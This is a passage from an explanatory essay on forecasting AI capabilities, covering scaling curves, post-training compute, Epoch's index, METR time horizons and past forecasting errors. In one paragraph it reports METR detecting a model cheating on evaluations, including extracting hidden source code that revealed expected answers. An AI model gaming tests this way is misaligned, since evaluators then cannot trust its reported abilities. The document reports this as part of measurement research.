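GSM8K comes with solutions, but for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, write them. They kept only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they had to be able to generate a correct solution to each one. The small Qwen models could not solve these problems, but other models already could. For a task beyond all existing models, human experts would have to write the solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect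 it to become harder to build tests that have verified, readable solutions and that models have not already mastered.

Most of the evidence is also retrospective. Snell and colleagues and van Adrichem and colleagues tested their methods mainly on models whose scores they could already measure, using benchmarks where larger models were known to improve. Ruan and colleagues' May 2024 formulas are the clearest exception. Hu and Liu's team also reports making its HumanEval prediction in advance, though only for a slightly larger model.

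Testing a forecasting method only on tasks where scores eventually rose does not show whether it can recognize when scores will stay flat. A forecaster who sees only zeros does not know whether the next model will improve at all, and a method that cannot distinguish the two cases will produce false alarms. The four benchmarks that Snell and colleagues used to check their method all showed a rise. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main comparison any family in which even the largest model scored zero, on the grounds that prediction would be trivial, although it is trivial only for someone who already knows the outcome.

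These limits matter most for dangerous abilities, which several of the researchers cite as a reason for their work. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which such abilities appear, but they did not try the method on safety tests. Writing down the solutions for such a test might be dangerous.

None of the methods can find an ability that nobody has thought to test. The New York University network needs the least preparation, because it can forecast tasks that were absent from its own training, but someone still has to test the language model on the new task during the first fifth of that model's training run. Ruan and colleagues could predict from weak models how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones on GSM8K, but only because other people had already discovered the technique.

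## Does the pattern hold when money goes into post-training and longer reasoning?

The pattern partly holds. Scores also rise along smooth curves during post-training, but only while a developer keeps to one method and one kind of task. Researchers have also tested these curves over much narrower ranges than the curves for pretraining. Post-training can also give a model new abilities without making it larger, so a forecaster who tracks only pretraining compute will miss them.

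### Why pretraining compute no longer measures investment

Each numbered GPT model used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If the old trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

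Epoch AI attributes the change to the relative cost of pretraining and post-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so tripling post-training would add only about 2% to the bill, while tripling pretraining would nearly triple it. Around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now achieve what used to take $200 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

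Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The final training run did not get larger, though someone who knew only that the budget was nearly doubling would probably have expected it to.

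GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it as an example of how predictable technical gains may not bring proportionate economic gains.

Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore guessed that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also notes that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a large model generates training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the smaller one's total.

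### The best scores at each level of pretraining

Pretraining compute may still limit how good a model can become after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this limit as the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 model checkpoints, most of them post-trained versions of public base models, and tested over 2,000 of these themselves.

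They did not use the highest score because it can be a fluke. For example, one version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, named "Benchmaxx" by its maker, scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to the logarithm of compute. They gave each model above the curve 49 times the weight of one equally far below it, which pushed the curve up towards the top scores. The table shows the resulting boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP.

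| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did later models fit the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Less well in the earliest comparison |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, the boundary kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
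| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

To test whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and checked it on the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the share cannot exceed 100% and so even a curve that is far too high is off by only 2 points. The result does show that no more than about 4% of newer models beat the old boundary on these tasks. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve, so knowing the compute helped only moderately. The researchers also checked each curve only within the range of compute it was fitted on, so the test provides no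 evidence about larger models.

The boundary changed much faster in mathematics. In a separate analysis by model size and date, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. The early boundary was therefore not a lasting limit on small models. Post-training may not account for all of the rise, because newer models of the same size may also have been pretrained on more or better text.

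Base models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than those with less, while the top scores after post-training rose much more consistently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the model's score before post-training. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the top score in a large group of models will vary less than the score of a single base model, and the curve fitted to the top scores was constrained not to fall. Base models scored close to that curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, which suggests that post-training improves reasoning and instruction following much more than knowledge.

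These are observations of models that developers chose to release, so they cannot show what would happen if a particular developer bought more compute. Models trained with more compute may also have better data or more skilled developers. The 7,000 checkpoints provide far fewer than 7,000 independent data points, because all versions of one base model have the same pretraining compute. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, accounts for 633 of the leaderboard models. The analysis also leaves out post-training compute. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new method could raise the boundary at any time. Forecasters would find out only when more new models than expected scored above it.

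### Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run

A developer can instead hold the base model and method fixed and forecast how much further training will help. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for mathematics problems with answers that software can check. They used this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after *C* units of reinforcement-learning compute, and *R₀* is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling the score approaches, *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 61%, and *B* is 2. It scores 45.5% at *C_mid*, about 55% with twice that compute and about 59% with four times as much. Pretraining loss also flattens out, but a developer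 can reach the flat part of this curve within a single run.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They then continued training to 100,000 hours, and the results closely followed the extended curve. For a larger model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 hours and extended it successfully to 45,000. These forecasts reached two to three times the computing used to fit the curve, compared with about 10,000 times for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

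The ceiling depends on technical details. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% with one method, but hardly mattered with the team's final recipe. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings. A forecast for one method is therefore little help in predicting how another will do. Some common methods also became unstable before they reached a large scale.

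The ceiling is also hard to estimate early in a run. When *C* is much smaller than *C_mid*, the gain is roughly (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B. If *B* is 2, two runs will look almost identical at first even if one has twice the possible gain of the other and reaches its midpoint with 41% more compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* avoids the problem by fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points.

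The same work links pretraining to reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained small language models on human chess games, showed them examples of reasoning written out as chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a lower pretraining loss predicted a better score after reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. A billion-parameter language model pretrained on mathematical text showed the same advantage from longer pretraining. This is encouraging for forecasters, although the chess models were small and had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.

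Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, so their forecasts are for problems like those used in training. Scores on other benchmarks usually improved too, but when each training step used fewer problems, they stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such forecasts depends on the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

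Training agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, adds more quantities to forecast. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have to treat the tasks, the environments where agents practise and the recorded attempts as separate kinds of data. A single measure of data was not enough to predict the best way to divide a budget.

### More attempts and longer answers

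Developers and users can also use more compute on each answer. The simplest way is to let the model try several times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 1% success rate, this chance is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

The gain on a whole test is harder to predict, because *p* differs from problem to problem. Cheng and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on a reasoning task called BoxNet, where it succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved practically all of them with 1,024 attempts at each, but it solved only 34%. It was fairly good at some problems and almost never solved most of the others. A forecaster therefore needs success rates for individual problems,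 much as in PassUntil, the repeated-sampling method described earlier.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Its average on single attempts rises from about 25% to 45%, but with 1,024 attempts it used to solve both problems and now solves only one. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in most of their comparisons, especially in mathematics. The chess experiments gave a similar result. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

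Letting a model reason for longer is another way to use more compute. Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit for each answer during training from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run correctly predicted that it would overtake the version with shorter answers. The gain came from training and answering with the higher limit together, so we can't infer from it how much a finished model would improve if users gave it more time.

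### Ranking base models before they can act as agents

A developer choosing a base model for an expensive round of post-training wants to know which will make the best coding agent. Testing the base models directly doesn't show this, because they score near zero on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which requires an agent to fix real software problems. They usually fail because they cannot operate the tools. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, presents another way to compare base models.

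They started with records of strong agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completing coding tasks. They replayed each record and ran the task's tests after every change to the code until they found the first change that made the tests pass. They then gave a base model everything before that change and measured the probability the model assigned to it, whether the model could pick it out from three alternatives that failed the tests, and whether any of up to 32 attempts of the model's own passed.

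The researchers compared measures of ten base models with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. The table shows how well each measure ranked the models, using records from DeepSWE, a different coding benchmark.

| Measure on the base model | Rank correlation with the later agent score |
|---|---|
| Probability of the decisive change | 0.964 |
| Success in 32 attempts | 0.951 |
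| Choice among four changes | 0.867 |
| RepoBench, completing code in large projects | 0.830 |
| MBPP, short programs | 0.091 |
| HumanEval, short programs | −0.394 |

The best result is equivalent to swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The HumanEval result shows why the choice of what to forecast matters. OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's HumanEval score, which was useful in 2023, but among these ten models a perfect forecast of HumanEval would not have identified the best future agents.

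Different companies had post-trained the ten models, and a company that makes good base models may also be good at post-training. Yu and colleagues therefore post-trained three of the base models in the same way. With one set of records, all three measures ranked these models correctly, but some measures did less well with other sets. With only three models, a random ranking would be right one time in six.

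Ranking models is easier than forecasting their scores. The three models that Yu and colleagues trained scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, while the publicly released versions scored 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%. The order was the same, but differences in post-training and test setup changed each score by 7 to 10 points. The order may be enough for a developer choosing between base models, but someone who wants to know when agents will be able to do a particular job needs the score.

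The hinting method of van Adrichem and colleagues forecasts scores, including those of post-trained models. But it predicts a large post-trained model's score from smaller models in the same family, so the developer must have post-trained those first. NVIDIA's method can start from a base model alone, but only if another agent has already completed the task. Neither method can forecast a base model's score after a kind of post-training that nobody has tried.

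### New abilities without a larger model

Progress in post-training is also predictable, but within narrower limits. A developer can forecast the average score on familiar problems for a given base model and training method, usually by extrapolating only a short distance. Abilities outside the training problems are much less predictable. Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model and one from Google's Gemma 3 family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

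The mathematics training raised the Qwen3 model's success rate on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. The model had not trained on BoxNet. Its number of parameters had not changed, so a forecaster who expected new abilities only from larger models would have had no reason to test it again.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates such abilities or makes existing ones easier to use. Cheng and colleagues found that their Qwen3 model used fewer strategies per question after training, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the base model. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

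In the chess experiments, an analysis of individual moves found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. Even if the model already had the ability to find those correct moves in some sense, an ordinary test of the model before this training would probably have missed it.

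## Do the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 show the same split?

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 show the same split. They have improved at a fairly steady rate on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, while their scores on particular tests have jumped, crept upwards or hardly moved. One large reservation is that these are trends over time, and developers rarely disclose how much compute they used for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much of any gain came from scale.

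### Combining benchmarks into one score

Any single benchmark is informative only for a while. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one if both score 0%, or a very good model from an even better one if both score 100%. The research organization Epoch AI therefore links many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41 in June 2026. Its *Included benchmarks* lists older tests, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, as well as newer ones for agents. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

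The method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. It assumes that

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Software estimates all these values at once from the published scores, which is possible because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

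The slope determines how suddenly scores rise. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4): WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
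| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, at 167 on its index. That is a rise of about 16 points a year from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimates of 14 to 15 points a year for the trend since 2024. At 15 points a year, the best models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about 11 months, but would need more than two years to do so on WeirdML. We should therefore expect some steep rises on single benchmarks even when the index rises steadily.

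Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark scores alone and assumes nothing about release dates or compute, so the steadiness is not built into the method. It does depend on what goes into the average. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can tune models to do well on certain benchmarks. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the index.

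Like the S-curves described earlier, the index is little help in forecasting an ability that no model has yet. Epoch AI can place a new benchmark on the index's scale properly only after some models have begun to succeed at it.

### The length of task a model can complete

The other widely used summary comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

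METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's on the tasks the agent completes.

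To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

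In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. A reading so close to the limit is good evidence that the model has a long horizon, but it is a poor estimate of the horizon's length.

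Errors in the human times are a further problem because they probably flatten the fitted curve, which moves the best models' 50% point to longer tasks. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might reduce the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% cut equals about two months of progress at the faster doubling rate, so it would not change the overall picture much.

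Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended so heavily on how cheating attempts were treated that METR could not give a robust figure.

The horizon also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which was around GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Results differ even more between fields. METR (2026) notes that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

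The two summaries roughly agreed for a time. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. At 15 points a year, that would mean a doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same rate for METR's earlier graph.

In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none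 of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Jumps on single tests

A new model can be far better than its predecessor on one test and barely better on another, as the table shows for three pairs of models. The GPT-5.2 scores come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The SRE-Bench scores for GPT-6 Astra come from Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, and the OSWorld scores come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The Claude Fable scores come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

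| Models | Test | Earlier score | Later score | Odds of success grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 17.6% | 52.9% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 50.8% | 55.6% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench (working out what compiled software does) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
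| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 |

The odds, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate, make a fairer comparison than percentage points because a model with a high score has less room to improve. In Epoch AI's formula, the logarithm of the odds rises by a benchmark's slope, α, for every point on the index. If only general capability had changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came out four weeks apart, the slope of ARC-AGI-2 would have to be eight or nine times that of SWE-Bench Pro. The slopes in Epoch AI's example differ by a factor of less than three, so it is more likely that something specific to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles improved as well. These pairs were chosen for contrast, so they don't show how common such differences are.

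ARC-AGI-3 is the most dramatic case. It places an agent in an unfamiliar, game-like environment, where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People solve essentially all of these environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup for comparing models.

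Suppose Astra is 10 index points more capable than Opus 4.6, which would be slightly ahead of the trend. ARC-AGI-3 would then need a slope of about 0.58, nearly three times that of the original ARC-AGI, to produce this rise in score. The benchmark may be that steep, or Astra may have gained something the index does not measure. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the result "a meaningful step change".

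Astra also scored 99.9% on the same benchmark without any change to the model. The standard setup removes the model's internal reasoning after every move. A second setup, which relies on a feature of OpenAI's own system, keeps that reasoning, and Astra scored 37 percentage points higher with it. Part of what looks like a new ability can therefore come from a change in how people run the model, as it did with chain-of-thought prompting in GPT-3.

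Mathematics scores rose almost as fast. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. A few months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

### Abilities that have lagged

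Other abilities have lagged behind the index. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to learn from experience. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat, even though its models' scores on many public benchmarks were rising quickly.

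*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A pass mark like this can miss a lot of progress, just as exact-match scoring can. The result is good evidence that a high index value does not guarantee useful work, but weak evidence that models have stopped improving at it.

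A model can also improve more in cost than in accuracy. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but at less than a third of the cost. If the company's own figures are right, a buyer with a fixed budget would notice a much larger improvement than someone who looked only at the scores.

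### Was Claude Mythos a break in the trend?

The clearest recent surprise was in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, much as METR does for software. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026, AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

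AISI updated its trend line after three months, but found that the next models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". The institute said it was unclear whether this was the start of a faster trend.

In May 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI progress, pointed out that Mythos lay close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's general index. On this view, Anthropic had released a model unusually good at one thing, while general progress had continued at its usual pace.

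Epoch AI's later analysis supports both sides. The researchers combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki gives a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months and puts GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. But the benchmarks mostly test whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known weakness. An attacker also has to find the weakness, and Epoch AI considered it unclear whether Mythos was ahead of trend at that (*The Epoch Brief*, June 2026).

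A model can get much better at writing exploits and still take only an ordinary step on the general index, because cyber tests make up a small part of that index. Marcus's point is a fair reply to anyone who took Mythos as proof that AI progress in general had sped up, but it offers no reassurance to people who have to defend computer networks.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, complicates the claim that general progress was steady. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate could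 explain the public models' scores, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

This finding is compatible with a steady trend in the public index. One company's models can improve faster than the overall frontier if they start behind it, and unreleased models do not appear on Epoch AI's graph. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version also uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Still, the speed-up is a reason not to treat an aggregate trend over time as a law, because the rate can change before outsiders have the data to see it.

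### Can these results show emergence with scale?

Wei and colleagues define emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones, but the results from 2025 and 2026 compare older models with newer ones. Newer models do not always take more compute to train, as GPT-5 showed, and they also differ from their predecessors in training data, post-training and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to the help AI models gave the company's researchers. A graph of scores against dates shows the combined effect of all these causes.

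Developers also choose which skills to improve. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Newsroom America credits it with driving the gains in both. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This fits the results above rather well, since gains were fast on FrontierMath and exploit tests but slow on designing evaluations. A large gain in a skill that a company trained its model on is not an emergent ability, although the size of the gain may surprise the company.

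Benchmark designers add another bias because they tend to build tests that current models fail. A test that models already pass attracts little interest, and Epoch AI looks for unsaturated benchmarks when it extends its index. Scores on such tests therefore start near zero. If models keep improving, the scores will rise, and on a steep benchmark they will rise quickly. ARC-AGI-3 would have looked much less remarkable if its designers had made it easier and launched it with a best score of 40%. Company announcements probably exaggerate the jumps further, since marketing teams usually choose the tests with the largest gains.

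Fable 5.2's robot control comes closest to an ability that nobody trained for. Its score on RoboDojo more than doubled, and it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says the improvement extends to "robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The skill could be a by-product of better vision and reasoning, but it could equally have come from practising similar robot tasks. Even if it was a by-product, that would not make it unforeseen, because a company can expect a skill to carry over to new tasks without training the model on them.

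## What can a forecaster predict from investment?

A forecaster can often predict how much developers will spend and how much compute that money will buy. General ability a year ahead is harder to predict, and the date when a model will first pass a particular test is harder still. Several groups have published forecasts since 2021, so we can compare their predictions with what happened.

### Forecasts that were too low

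In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a competition on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57.1% and the best system scored 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7% and the best system scored 50.3%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than forecast, but progress in resisting deliberately misleading images was slower.

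Bowman points out that after one year the language-model results had already passed the consensus for 2024. But the size of the error on MATH depended on timing, because Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% on the day the forecasts came due. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Hypermind's software may partly explain the forecasters' error, because it limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Steinhardt therefore cites a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which used software without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3% even by 2026.

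Some forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own forecasts from July 2022, which he made in a one-hour exercise with his research group. The true MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had estimated would come from simply combining two existing techniques.

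A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes on MATH, MMLU, a reading benchmark and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The four failures are not independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all four outcomes. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

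The institute found another large miss in a survey from late 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out in a comment that this set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the experts expected about two. A score of 5 out of 15 has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The experts were probably too cautious, but models did not make five years of progress in a few weeks.

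### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the year-end results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
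| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

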